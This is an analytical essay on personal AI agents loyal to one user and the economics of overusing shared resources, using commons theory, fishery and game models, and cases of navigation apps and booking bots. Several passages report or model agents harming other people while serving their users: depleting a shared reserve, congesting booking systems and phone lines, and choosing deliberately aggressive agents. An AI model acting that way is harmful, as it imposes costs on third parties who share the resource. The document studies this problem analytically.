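# Personal AI Agents Loyal to One User and the Overuse of Shared Resources

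## Shared resources, personal agents and the worry about loyalty

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person by booking, buying, scheduling and negotiating. Much of what people want from such an agent comes from resources that others also use, such as a fishing ground, an irrigation canal, a clinic's appointment book or a research group's computing budget. Each agent can serve its own user well while the agents together use up what all the users need. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, in which a shared resource is overused because each user takes what is individually best. They studied it among herders, fishers and farmers long before people could delegate such work to software.

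### Common-pool resources

A common-pool resource is one where keeping people away is difficult or costly, and where whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 review in *Science* by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, applies the term to both natural and built systems, from groundwater basins to the World Wide Web.

A fishery fits the definition because open water is expensive to patrol, and each fish one boat catches is one the other boats can't. An irrigation canal also fits, because any farmer along it can open a gate, and the water one farmer takes doesn't reach the fields downstream.

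A shared compute budget is a newer case. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulate a laboratory in which four to sixteen researchers each give an agent a queue of jobs. The agents share one overnight allowance of tokens, the small units of text by which providers meter language model use, and the allowance is smaller than total demand. This case fits less closely, because an administrator can quickly revoke an access key, but anyone with a key can still use up tokens the others were counting on. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget.

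Public goods, like common-pool goods, are hard to keep people from using, but one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. A weather forecast, for example, is just as available to the next listener. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom sorted goods by these two properties and treated both as matters of degree. The degree can change with use. Margaret McKean, in a chapter for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, argues that crowding is turning many public goods into common-pool goods. A road, for instance, is close to a public good when it is empty but not at rush hour.

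The stock of a resource is the amount in existence, and the sustainable yield is the amount users can take each period without shrinking the stock. Overuse means taking more than the sustainable yield. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish and the population grows by 100 tonnes a year. Boats can land 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. If they land 150, the stock falls to 950 after one year, and if fewer fish produce fewer young, the same catch will reduce the stock by more the year after.

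Depletion means that use today reduces what is left for later. Congestion lowers everyone's benefit now and ends when use falls. *Reformulating the Commons* gives fisheries as a case of both, since boats can crowd one another within a season and overharvesting can destroy the stock. The difference affects how long the harm from a mistake lasts. A clinic whose phone lines are jammed on Monday can work normally on Tuesday, while a fish stock may need many years to recover, if it recovers at all. The overnight token budget is between the two, because tokens spent at one in the morning are gone for the rest of the night, but a fresh allowance arrives the next evening.

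### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's correction

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in a 1968 article, using the example of a pasture open to every herder. As Ostrom and colleagues summarise his argument, a rational user keeps taking until his own expected benefits equal his own expected costs, and ignores the costs to everyone else.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each can add one more cow or none. An extra cow is worth 100 to its owner and does 150 of damage to the grazing, which all ten herders bear equally. The owner gains 100, bears 15 of the damage and comes out 85 ahead, while the other nine lose 135 between them. The same is true for every herder, so all ten add a cow, and each gains 100 but loses 150. Ten extra cows is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own. The social optimum,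 the pattern of use that gives the group the largest total benefit, is no extra cows.

Hardin saw two solutions, "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise". Ostrom spent much of her career showing that there are others, and that Hardin had described a special case. His pasture was open access, meaning that nothing limited who could use it or how much they could take. A village also has a commons when its members hold a pasture together, keep outsiders off it and agree on how many animals each may graze, but there the rules limit use. Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Commons, Revisited* attributes Hardin's error to confusing the resource with the way people govern it, and open access with sharing on terms that a community sets.

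Ostrom and colleagues accept that open access to a valuable resource leads to degradation, but they reject, on the historical record, the idea that users cannot solve the problem themselves. They cite a comparison of grasslands across northern Asia. Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional group property and move long distances between seasonal pastures, and about a tenth of its pasture in the area compared was degraded. The figure was about three-quarters in the Russian part, where the state had imposed collectives with permanent settlements, and more than a third in China, which had imposed collectives and later divided the land among households. The three countries differ in many ways besides property law, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it counts against the view that the state and the market are the only remedies. Ostrom and colleagues also point to design principles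 shared by institutions that have governed such resources for generations, and warn that no single type of property works everywhere.

A second correction bears more directly on AI agents. Hardin's prediction assumes users who are selfish, indifferent to norms and focused on short-term gain. According to Ostrom and colleagues, that model predicts behavior well in competitive markets but poorly in field studies and experiments where people can talk, punish one another or change the rules. It does better when people can't do those things. In the laboratory experiments Ostrom describes in her Nobel lecture, isolated and anonymous participants overharvested. Letting them communicate reduced the overharvesting, although standard game theory predicts that talk alone should make no difference.

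Real groups include people who never cooperate in these situations, people who cooperate once they are sure that others won't exploit them, people who cooperate first and hope for a return, and perhaps a few genuine altruists. Cooperation can take hold and grow if the group doesn't start with too many people who never cooperate. It also helps a great deal if users can recognise one another and earn a reputation for being trustworthy.

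### Agents for sale, and for free

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) is a book-length study written largely at Google DeepMind and Google Research. It defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and executes sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Economists would call the user the principal, the person for whom an agent acts.

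Such assistants were a forecast in 2024 and a consumer product by late 2026. Google launched Gemini Spark in May 2026 for paying subscribers (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). On 17 November, Google vice president Josh Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) that the assistant, now called Tasks in Gemini, was free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that the free version is for hundreds of millions of people. Meta had launched a competitor, Muse, in the United States in September. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's promise of an agent for everyone that will "work 24/7 on your behalf".

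In one of Woodward's own examples, he asked Gemini to get an early Friday service appointment for the family car. It called the two nearest dealerships at once, waited through the hold music, booked a time and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes. Although this is plainly good service for Woodward, it tied up two businesses' phone lines to make one booking. Nobody would notice one family doing this, but if most of a dealership's customers did, the lines would congest, and each customer would then have a reason to have their agent call more places, and earlier. The dealerships have some defence, since Gemini discloses that it is an AI and a business can opt out of its calls.

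### Aligned with the user, or with everyone affected

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that this leaves open which people. They call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

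In their example, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he specified his goal too narrowly. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wanted and the failure is social. The software is identical in both cases. A fishing agent that fills its user's boat from a shrinking stock is like the recommender in the second case. It is directly aligned with its user, but it leaves fewer fish for the other boats.

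Social alignment requires weighing externalities as society would, which need not mean eliminating them. Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that this is difficult. A utilitarian would add up everyone's welfare, a follower of John Rawls would look to the person who is worst off, and results going back to Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow show that there is no generally satisfactory way to merge many people's preferences into one complete ranking. Society can still form a partial ranking, covering the choices on which people broadly agree. Small groups tend to agree on more than large ones, which is mildly encouraging for a resource shared by few people, such as a village canal, but less so for one shared by many, such as an ocean.

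Until recently, society has imposed its norms on the people and companies that operate AI systems and relied on them to pass the norms on. Korinek and Balwit say this is enough to make the systems socially aligned only if operators comply perfectly and their systems do exactly what the operators intend. They add that new capabilities can make old norms inadequate. For example, surveillance was rare when it took a great deal of labour, so a legal limit would have been redundant, but society needed one once AI made it much less laborious. The same seems to apply to shared resources. No town needed a rule against ringing every garage in the county for one appointment, because the time spent on hold deterred people.

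### Why loyalty might make overuse worse

Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Iason Gabriel argue in the cooperation chapter of the *Ethics* study that loyal assistants could aggravate problems of this sort. They begin with collective action problems, in which a group does best if everyone cooperates but each member can gain by defecting while the others cooperate. A common-pool resource under open access is one example. Another, which they give in the chapter, is whether to buy a ticket for the neighbourhood fireworks when the view from the street is perfectly good.

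If each member has an assistant whose sole aim is that member's benefit, defection may appear to be the rational course of action, Gabriel and colleagues write. They are right to say "may", because most people, as Korinek and Balwit observe, are not pure egoists, and a directly aligned system takes others into account as far as its operator does. Even a selfish user who will meet the same neighbours next season can have good reason to hold back, and a competent agent would take that reason into account. Defection is most likely to appear rational where users are strangers and don't expect to meet again.

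People who share a resource often restrain themselves because of norms and because others are watching. User-aligned assistants would give a great many people a powerful means of "enacting self-interest without necessarily abiding by the social norms" and reputational pressures that usually curb it. A farmer who opens the gate out of turn has to face the neighbours, but an agent that does it doesn't, and its user may not even know. In terms of Ostrom's mixed groups, people who would have cooperated are now represented by agents that never do, so the share of non-cooperators rises without any change in people's character.

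Whether agents lack norms is an empirical question. Gabriel and colleagues themselves describe a user-aligned agent as one that pursues the user's goals within constraints drawn from society's values, which developers either write in or have the model learn from human feedback. The argument assumes a purely user-aligned agent, which no assistant on the market is likely to be. Only experiments can show how much restraint these assistants keep when a shared resource is running out.

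The law could fill the gap for some problems. An assistant doesn't need to reflect on whether to pay for goods in a shop, and developers can build that rule in, provided that penalties stop any of them from winning customers by breaking it. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that this works in general. They argue that many dilemmas are hard to codify because the acceptable solution depends on context and shifts with what others do, so no list written in advance would cover them. This seems right for fireworks and courtesy on the road, but it is less convincing for fisheries and canals, where people have long written down quotas and turns.

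It follows from these premises that assistants could together produce a bad result for their users even though each acts in its own user's interest. Whether they make things worse, though, depends on how people used the resource before. Where access is open and people already take whatever pays, a loyal agent has no restraint to remove, and it can do harm only by being faster, cheaper or more thorough. The loss of restraint should be greatest where informal norms had limited what people took. The chapter's evidence doesn't separate these cases. Its nearest example is software that buys up tickets for resale, which has undermined fair pricing, but those programs work for resellers and are weak evidence of what happens when every fan has an agent. The chapter also raises the more hopeful possibility that assistants could act as mediators and help groups to organise.

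Agents can overuse a shared resource without being selfish. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 10. Each correctly checks that its own spending of 6 is within the limit, but neither can see the other's spending, and together they spend 12. Two public-spirited agents could make the same mistake, so making agents less loyal would not by itself prevent it.

Designers can respond in three ways. A user-loyal design has the agent pursue only its user's interest, within the law. A collectively constrained design changes the agent's objective to give weight to other people's interests or limit what the agent may take. An institution-embedded design keeps the agent loyal to its user but constrains it from outside, through access rules, quotas, monitoring and penalties.

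## How much a perfectly loyal agent takes

If a perfectly loyal agent takes exactly what a well-informed, self-interested user would take, economists' long-standing models of such users also describe the agent. Handing the work to software changes the outcome only if it changes a quantity in the model, such as the cost of effort, the number of users or the weight they give to the future.

### A single period

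N users share a resource, and each decides how much effort to put in, such as hours of fishing, hours of pumping or number of phone calls. One user's effort is x, and the group's total is X. Each unit of effort costs c and returns a − bX, so the return falls as the group's total effort rises. A user's net gain is x(A − bX), where A = a − c.

A planner who wants the largest total benefit maximises X(A − bX) by choosing X = A/2b, which gives a total benefit of A²/4b.

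When an agent works for one user, one more unit of effort earns that user A − bX but lowers the return on each of the user's own x units by b. The agent stops adding effort when the gain equals the loss, at A − bX = bx. It ignores the fall in the return on everyone else's units because its user doesn't bear that loss. When all N agents do this, each puts in A/((N+1)b), for a total of NA/((N+1)b). This is the Nash equilibrium, and in it the group gets 4N/(N+1)² of the planner's total benefit.

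| Users | Total effort, as a share of A/b | Share of the best total benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4% |

With one user the agent is the planner, and the loss grows with every user added.

The share of the best total benefit that the group keeps depends only on N, the number of users. If agents make the resource easier to use for a fixed group, A and everyone's benefit rise, but the group still falls short of the best total by the same percentage. In this game, easier use does harm when it brings in more users. If the number of users rises from five to ten, the share kept falls from 56% to 33%, and A would have to rise by about 30% to keep the total benefit the same.

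Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, analyse a laboratory version with eight participants, A = 18 and b = 0.25. The best total is 36, and the equilibrium total is 64, or 8 each. If one participant takes nothing out of public spirit, the other seven play the same game with one fewer user, so each raises its take from 8 to 9 and the total falls to 63. The abstainer gives up 8 units to reduce total use by one. Loyal agents would raise their take just as selfish people do, and probably sooner.

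Real participants came close to the prediction. In the last round, when nobody could hope to be rewarded later for restraint, the average totals in six groups ranged from 60 to 78. Most people are not purely selfish, so Falk and colleagues explain this result by assuming that some participants dislike ending up either behind or ahead of others, and will hold back if the rest do. In an equilibrium where everyone takes the same amount, one purely selfish member among the eight is enough to bring the group's total to 64, because the fair-minded members won't hold back while someone exploits them. If a quarter of people are selfish, only about 10% of eight-person groups will have no selfish member. There can also be equilibria in which only some members hold back, but they require more than half the group to be unselfish and to strongly dislike being ahead.

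Gabriel and colleagues worried about assistants that lack their users' norms. In this model, one such assistant can be enough to undo the restraint of the other seven users. The result depends on users being unable to talk to or punish one another. In the experiments that Falk and colleagues review, groups earned an average of 21% of the best net return without communication, 55% with one chance to communicate, and 73% with repeated chances. When members could pay to fine one another, they mostly fined whoever took the most. Use fell modestly, but the cost of the fines used up most of the gain.

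### A fish stock that anyone may fish

The one-period game has no stock to run down. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fishing came from the fact that the fishery yields no economic rent, which is the surplus left after fishers have paid their costs. The Gordon–Schaefer model, which FAO's *Bioeconomic Models* presents as a tool for predicting the effects of fishery management, combines this idea with a simple model of fish population growth.

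A fish stock of size B grows each year by rB(1 − B/K), where r is the growth rate and K is the capacity, the size at which the population stops growing. Growth is greatest when the stock is at half of capacity. Boats catch qEB, where E is effort and q is the catch per unit of effort and stock. At a price of p, a unit of effort brings in pqB and costs c. Under open access, new boats arrive or existing ones go out more often as long as pqB is more than c. Effort stops increasing when the two are equal, which leaves a stock of c/(pq).

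With a capacity of 100 tonnes, a growth rate of 0.4 and c/(pq) equal to 50, the stock settles at 50 tonnes and the boats land 10 tonnes a year, the most this population can sustain. If the cost of effort halves, fishing becomes profitable again at that stock, so effort rises until the stock falls to 25 tonnes. Growth there is only 7.5 tonnes a year, and so is the catch. The fleet now uses 50% more effort to land 25% less fish, and its surplus is still zero.

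This is how a lower cost of effort worsens a tragedy of the commons. A personal agent reduces c whenever c includes the user's time. In this model, an hour on hold or a walk to the canal gate at night counts as effort, and under open access it protects the stock. The change would look like progress at first. If effort rises immediately to its new level, the boats land fish at a rate of 15 tonnes a year while the stock is still 50, and the catch falls below its old level only later.

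Cheaper effort does not always reduce the catch, though. If fishing had been so expensive that the stock stood at 80, halving the cost would take the stock to 40 and raise the yearly catch from 6.4 tonnes to 9.6. Lower costs start to reduce the catch once the stock is near or below half of capacity. *Modern fishing technology and profitability in a second best situation* has a similar result for a fishery with a fixed number of harvesters who each maximise only current profit. Better technology eventually reduces their profits if they already fish the stock heavily, and raises them if they fish it lightly or moderately.

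The same technology that reduces the catch under open access would more than double the profit of an owner who controlled the whole fishery. To make the largest sustained yearly profit, the owner would keep the stock halfway between the open-access level and full capacity. At the original cost, that means a stock of 75, a yearly catch of 7.5 tonnes and a profit worth 2.5 tonnes of fish. When the cost halves, the owner lets the stock fall to 62.5, catches 9.4 tonnes a year and makes a profit worth 5.6 tonnes.

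A closed group of loyal agents leaves the stock between the open-access level and the single owner's level. If each user chooses a steady level of effort and the stock adjusts to the total effort, the fishery has the same form as the one-period game, with a equal to pqK and b equal to pq²K/r. At the original cost, five such users would hold the stock at about 58, closer to the 50 of open access than to the owner's 75.

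### Users who look ahead

Fishers under open access respond only to this year's profit. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models users who can foresee depletion and so might avoid it. They know how the fish grow and what their rivals will do, and they care about all their future catches as well as this year's.

The stock is measured as a fraction of its untouched size. If the users leave y in the water, it grows to y^α by the next period, where the growth exponent α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, a quarter of the untouched stock grows to a half. Each user values a catch by its logarithm, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. The discount factor δ is the weight a user puts on a benefit one period ahead compared with the same benefit now.

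Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, solve the game step by step for two users. A planner leaves the share s = αδ of the stock unharvested each period, so the planner leaves more when fish grow back well and when the future counts for more. A loyal agent has a weaker reason to leave fish, because its rivals will take some of whatever grows from them. If each of N agents takes the share λ, then in equilibrium

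1 − Nλ = s(1 − (N − 1)λ).

The left side is the share the group leaves. The right side is the planner's share multiplied by the part of any extra fish that the rivals won't take next period. Solving for λ gives s/(N − (N−1)s), which is s/(2 − s) for two users. *Fish Wars* extends the game to any number of countries and to coalitions among them.

With α at one half and δ at 0.96, the planner leaves 48% of the stock each period, two loyal agents leave 32%, five leave 16% and ten leave 8%. With this growth exponent, the stock settles at the same percentages of its untouched size. The catch per period settles at 25% of the untouched stock for the planner and 13% for five agents combined. All the agents know they would be better off with the planner's policy.

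The stock shrinks in this game but survives because the model assumes that a nearly exhausted population recovers extremely fast. As the stock gets smaller, y^α becomes very large compared with y. Amir and Nannerup also consider growth at a constant rate, where a small stock grows no faster than a large one. If the stock grows by 15% a period and the discount factor is 0.9, it increases by 3.5% each period under a planner, but with two rival users it shrinks by about 6% each period towards zero. Whether foresighted loyal agents destroy a resource or only keep it at a low level therefore depends a good deal on how it grows when it is scarce.

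*Appropriation Externalities in the Commons*, a laboratory study of a simulated groundwater basin, measures how much worse the outcome is when pumping in one round raises the cost in later ones. Two users buy water at a price that rises with the amount pumped. When each round starts afresh, so that congestion is the only problem, the equilibrium is worth about 94% of the best outcome with two users and 79% with five. When costs carry over between rounds, it is worth only 76% even with two. The best plan is then for each user to take 6 units in each of ten rounds. In equilibrium, each takes about 34 in the first round, 16 in the second and 8 in the third, and by the seventh there is nothing worth pumping, because each user hurries to get the cheap water near the surface before the other does. Students who played this version did about as well as the equilibrium predicts, while those who played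 the versions with fresh rounds did considerably worse than predicted.

Amir and Nannerup show that self-interested users can reach the planner's result if each commits at the start to a binding schedule of catches for the whole game. Once the others' catches are fixed, a user who takes an extra fish today bears the entire loss of its future growth, so each user has the same reason as the planner to leave it. No user gains by departing from their schedule while the others keep to theirs. The result requires that the stock grow predictably and that users affect one another only through it, and Amir and Nannerup expect a regulator to penalise departures. Agents could draw up such schedules easily, but real fish stocks don't grow predictably, and a schedule fixed in advance can't respond to a bad year.

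### When the threat of retaliation is enough

In the fish war, each user considers only the current stock, not what other users did earlier. Users who remember one another's conduct can instead hold back as long as everyone else does, and return to overuse if anyone breaks the agreement.

The one-period game, repeated indefinitely, shows when such a threat works. Take five users and choose units so that the best total benefit is 250 a period. Each gets 50 if all hold back. A user who breaks the agreement and takes whatever is individually best, while the other four still hold back, gets 90. Afterwards everyone returns to the Nash equilibrium, where each gets about 28. Cheating thus gains 40 once and loses about 22 in every later period. Whether it pays depends on the discount factor, and for N users restraint holds if

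δ ≥ (N+1)²/((N+1)² + 4N).

The threshold discount factor is 0.64 for five users, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. The threat to return to overuse is credible because carrying it out means playing the Nash equilibrium, in which no user can gain by changing only their own use. The overuse doesn't have to last forever. With five users and a discount factor of 0.9, three periods of it are enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

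The discount factor depends on more than patience. A user who values next season as much as this one, but has a 30% chance of leaving before it comes, should act on a factor of 0.7, which is enough to sustain restraint in a group of five but not in a group of ten. Slow detection also lowers the factor. If it is 0.9 a year and cheating goes unnoticed for five years, the relevant factor is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and restraint fails even among five users. Users therefore need to observe one another's catches promptly, care about later periods, and expect to meet again. Agents could speed up detection by reporting what they take. They could also make repeat encounters less likely if it becomes easy to send an agent to any fishery or clinic with spare capacity and never come back.

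A stock that users can fish down quickly is much harder to protect with threats. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, studied countries that share a mobile fish stock and threaten to fish it down to the open-access level if one of them cheats. With slow-growing fish and low costs, threats could sustain cooperation among only 2 countries at a discount factor of 0.9, where the formula allows up to 33. The limit was 3 countries at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. The cheat gets the whole profit from running down the stock in one season, while all the countries share the later loss. This is a reason to expect retaliation to work better against congestion than against depletion.

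The number of countries that threats can keep cooperating roughly doubles as the lowest cost of catching a fish rises from a tenth of its price to nine-tenths, because cheating gains a country less when fishing is expensive. Lower costs therefore weaken voluntary restraint as well as reducing the open-access stock. Unequal costs weaken restraint even more. Hannesson finds that when one country can fish somewhat more cheaply than the rest, the number soon drops to little more than two, because that country can still profit at stock levels where the others have to stop. A group might lose its restraint in the same way if one member has a much better agent than the others.

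Cooperation is more likely when fish move slowly between areas, each controlled by one user, because a user who cheats can then deplete only its own part of the stock. In one case with a factor of 0.85, Hannesson finds that threats can keep seven users cooperating. Any number can cooperate if the others discover cheating immediately and respond in the same season.

Users may not arrive at restraint even when these thresholds allow it to last, because permanent overuse is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many patterns in between. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added threats of this kind to the fish war and found a range of possible outcomes, which includes the planner's outcome only under certain conditions on growth and patience. Users have to settle on one of these outcomes somehow, which may partly explain why talking helped so much in the laboratory.

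Loyalty to a person's long-run interests differs from loyalty to their current request. A farmer who asks an agent for as much water as it can get tonight also has an interest in the state of the canal next August and in how the neighbours will react when they find out. An agent that treats tonight's request as its whole task uses a discount factor of zero, giving the future no weight. In the repeated game it always cheats, and in the fish war a group of such agents leaves no fish. An agent loyal to the farmer's interests over many seasons would often keep to the agreement even if it cared nothing for the neighbours. In an experiment reported in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran down a shared reserve as impatient users would.

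Patience alone doesn't prevent overuse, because the foresighted users in the fish war still overfish. It helps most when agents can also see and respond to what others take.

### Choosing an agent more aggressive than oneself

So far each agent has pursued its user's actual interest, but a user might do better with one that doesn't. In the one-period game, a loyal agent takes less when it expects others to take more, so a user whose agent is known to be greedy can make the other agents take less. The idea that hiring someone under a public contract can be a useful commitment goes back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1960. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied it to firms whose owners reward managers for sales as well as profit so that the managers compete more aggressively than profit-maximisers would.

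The same reasoning applies to two users of a shared resource. Each user first chooses a bonus θ, which makes their agent act as if every unit of effort were worth θ more than it is. The agents see both bonuses and then choose their effort. If neither user sets a bonus, total effort is 0.67 of A/b, as in the table above, and each user gets 0.111 of A²/b. If only the first user sets one, the best choice is A/4. That user's agent then puts in 0.50 of A/b, and the other agent reduces its effort to 0.25 of A/b. The first user's benefit rises to 0.125 of A²/b, and the second's falls to 0.0625.

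The second user has the same option. When each user chooses the best bonus given the other's, both set it at A/5. Total effort rises to 0.80 of A/b, compared with an optimum of 0.50, and each user gets only 0.08. The two now keep 64% of the best total benefit, where agents that simply pursued their interests would have kept 89%. The loss grows with the number of users. Five users who chose their agents this way would keep about 15%, compared with 56% for five with straightforwardly loyal agents. Each user acts selfishly and rationally in choosing an agent that overstates what effort is worth, but all of them end up worse off than if such agents were unavailable.

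This only works if the others can observe the bonus. If they can't, changing it doesn't affect what they take and only pushes the user's own agent past the point where more effort is worthwhile. Each user is then better off setting the bonus to zero, and the outcome returns to 0.67. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that, under certain conditions, contracts that outsiders can't observe don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. Roughly, everyone must know that some contract gets the agent to do the job properly, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Software that has no interests of its own and follows instructions faithfully seems to come close to meeting these conditions.

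Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found an exception for games in which players move in turn and only one of them can hire an agent. In their example, one player offers another either $1 or $5 out of $6, and the second accepts or refuses. A second player acting in person would accept $1 as better than nothing, so the first offers $1. If the second player instead hires an agent under a contract that the first can't see, the first can infer that the agent has orders to refuse $1, since nobody would pay for an agent who would accept it anyway. The first player therefore offers $5.

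That inference holds only if hiring an agent is costly and serves no other purpose. A free assistant that people use to save time gives the other side little reason to suspect tough instructions. Users also rarely publish their instructions and can change them in seconds, whereas Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody renegotiates the contract once play begins. The case for strategic aggression therefore looks weak for individual users. It is stronger for companies that sell agents, because a product's default behavior can become common knowledge, and a firm could advertise an assistant that never gives up a place in the queue. Visible objectives could also encourage restraint, if an agent could prove that it will hold back as long as the others do.

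## What happens when software for single users competes for shared capacity

Delegating a task to software can increase the use of a shared resource in five ways. It makes each attempt easier, and in the fishery model, lower fishing costs deplete an open-access stock. It brings in people who wouldn't have taken the trouble themselves. It removes the embarrassment that might stop a person from holding three tables for one dinner. Use can also grow faster than companies and governments revise their rules, and similar programs with the same information tend to act at the same moment.

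Most of the evidence so far comes from navigation apps, booking bots, charging timers and other tools simpler than today's personal agents. Nearly all of it concerns congestion, so it applies better to queues than to resources that overuse can deplete, such as fish stocks.

### Route-finding apps

A navigation app looks for its own driver's quickest route. The economist Arthur Pigou explained in 1920 why such choices can slow everyone down. In the usual modern version of his example, two roads join a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes a full hour only if everybody does. No driver can lose by choosing the narrow road, so they all end up on it and the average trip takes an hour.

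If the drivers split evenly, half would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. This is the lowest possible average, because (1 − x) + x² is smallest when x is 1/2. Researchers call the ratio of the average time when drivers choose selfishly to the lowest possible average, here 4/3, the price of anarchy. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it can't exceed 4/3 on any network where delay rises in a straight line with traffic.

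An app makes a difference here only if drivers weren't already choosing the quickest road. Suppose people without the app stay on the wide road out of habit, while the app sends all its users down the narrow one. If a share p of drivers have it, the average trip takes (1 − p) + p² hours. That is 60 minutes with no users, 45 with half the drivers using it, about 50 with four-fifths and 60 again with everyone. The average trip gets shorter until half the drivers have the app. After that, each new user still saves time but adds more than that, in total, to other users' trips.

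*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found a similar pattern in simulated city traffic, using GPS records of real trips and route recommendations from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic they also reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit weakened, vanished or reversed as adoption rose. The simulation can vary adoption while keeping everything else the same. In real cities, navigation apps spread over the same years as ride-hailing and home delivery, so their effects are hard to separate.

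The effect of selfish routing also depends on which routes drivers would otherwise take. *The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020) simulated drivers on networks that included England's highways. When the starting routes ignored traffic, a small share of drivers switching to routes that were faster for them improved the flow for everyone. When drivers started from an optimised plan and delays rose steeply with traffic, the same switching increased average travel time, including for those who stuck to the plan. An app loyal to its user would therefore improve on the choices of uninformed drivers but could disrupt a coordinated system.

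Apps can also send too many drivers the same way at once. If they all find the narrow road clear and recommend it until the next update, the road fills up, and that update sends everyone back. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models this kind of feedback to examine how live recommendations can make a network less efficient. In the model, the share of drivers on each route changes in response to traffic density.

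People who live along the shortcut are harmed in ways that drivers' travel times don't measure. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, danger outside schools, jams that block the way to hospitals, and road damage that local authorities and residents pay to repair. The road damage is a small case of depletion, and the rest is congestion. Complaints about this traffic are easier to find than measurements of how much of it apps cause. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) notes that most studies of navigation systems model a single corridor or a small network with different percentages of app users.

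Towns have mostly responded by changing which routes are open. In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to through traffic at rush hour, but a judge struck down the ordinance that August. In Pigou's example, a toll on the narrow road that drivers valued at half an hour would produce the efficient, even split, even if each loyal app considered only its own user's interests, as long as it counted the toll as a cost to that user.

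### Tables, tennis courts and driving tests

A restaurant with forty tables can seat forty parties at a time, no matter how many agents try to book. Extra attempts can still overload the booking site, change who gets a table, or leave tables empty.

In *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (2026), Jackson describes an entrepreneur whom the booking platform Resy banned in August. His AI agent had looked for a table at one New York steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Even 200 checks an hour comes to 4,800 a day. A person taking ten seconds per check would need more than 13 hours to do the same, and that effort had kept this kind of searching rare.

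Restaurants often release tables at a fixed time, so all the agents arrive at the site at once. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (2026), Barmann recounts trying to book a San Francisco restaurant at noon on the day reservations opened. Every table for a month was gone within about 90 seconds. He doubts that people made all the bookings by hand, but he has no evidence of how many agents took part. Bots were already hoarding reservations before personal agents were common. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that seats at one popular bar were selling for $340 each on a resale site.

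*Bots Gone Wild* (Merklin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation in which a commercial bot secured one of London's roughly 1,400 public tennis courts within nine seconds of bookings opening. The bot's developer charges £1 per successful booking.

Suppose 100 players want 20 court slots and each has a one-in-five chance. If ten players use bots, all ten get courts, and the other 90 have a one-in-nine chance at the remaining ten. Once 20 players have bots, nobody gets a court by hand. When all 100 have them, the odds return to one in five and the same number of people play, but together they now pay the developer £20 each time slots open. Merklin objects to a third party charging for better access to a public court, but admits she would cheerfully pay the £1 if she regularly struggled to get one.

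The bots didn't create the shortage. The number of adults in England who play at least twice a month is about 40% higher than before the pandemic, and between July and September players booked roughly 94% of peak hours at six of the busiest venues. Removing the bots would change who plays at those times but add very few games. Bots also help some people with a fair claim to a court, such as those who are at work when booking opens. Merklin once tried to book two courts for a player who had a match when booking opened, and got only one.

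Several London councils have banned automated bookings, but the bans are difficult to enforce because a bot can imitate a person and spread its requests over many accounts. A limit on how many bookings each person can hold is easier to check. Tennis In Lambeth's *Terms Of Use & Privacy Notice* (2026) allows one slot a day and lets the council delete bookings made through duplicate accounts. New slots still open at 8pm each day, however, so booking quickly remains an advantage. Merklin suggests a lottery, in which speed wouldn't help as long as each person had only one entry.

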